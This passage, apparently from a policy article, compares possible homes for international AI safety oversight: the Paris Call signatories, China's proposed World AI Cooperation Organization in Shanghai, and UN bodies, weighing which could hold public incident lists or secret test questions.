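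Agreements between governments have been broader and vaguer. On September 22, 2026, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. A body built on the Paris Call would therefore lack the two main rival states and one of the Standard Authority's three founders.

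In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. It would give many developing countries a say that they don't have in the institutes' network or in an American industry group. But the United States would fear tampering and exclusion if a safety tool were kept in Shanghai, as China would if it were kept in California.

The United Nations includes both countries. Its scientific panel on AI has published principles and standards, which CEPA describes as part of a "cacophony" of national and international efforts. The panel gives advice and doesn't run software. A UN body could keep a small, public list, such as definitions and numbers for AI incidents, much as the ITU keeps the list of telephone country codes. It would be much less suited to holding secret test questions, because its voting members would include the states whose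 companies had the most to gain from seeing them.
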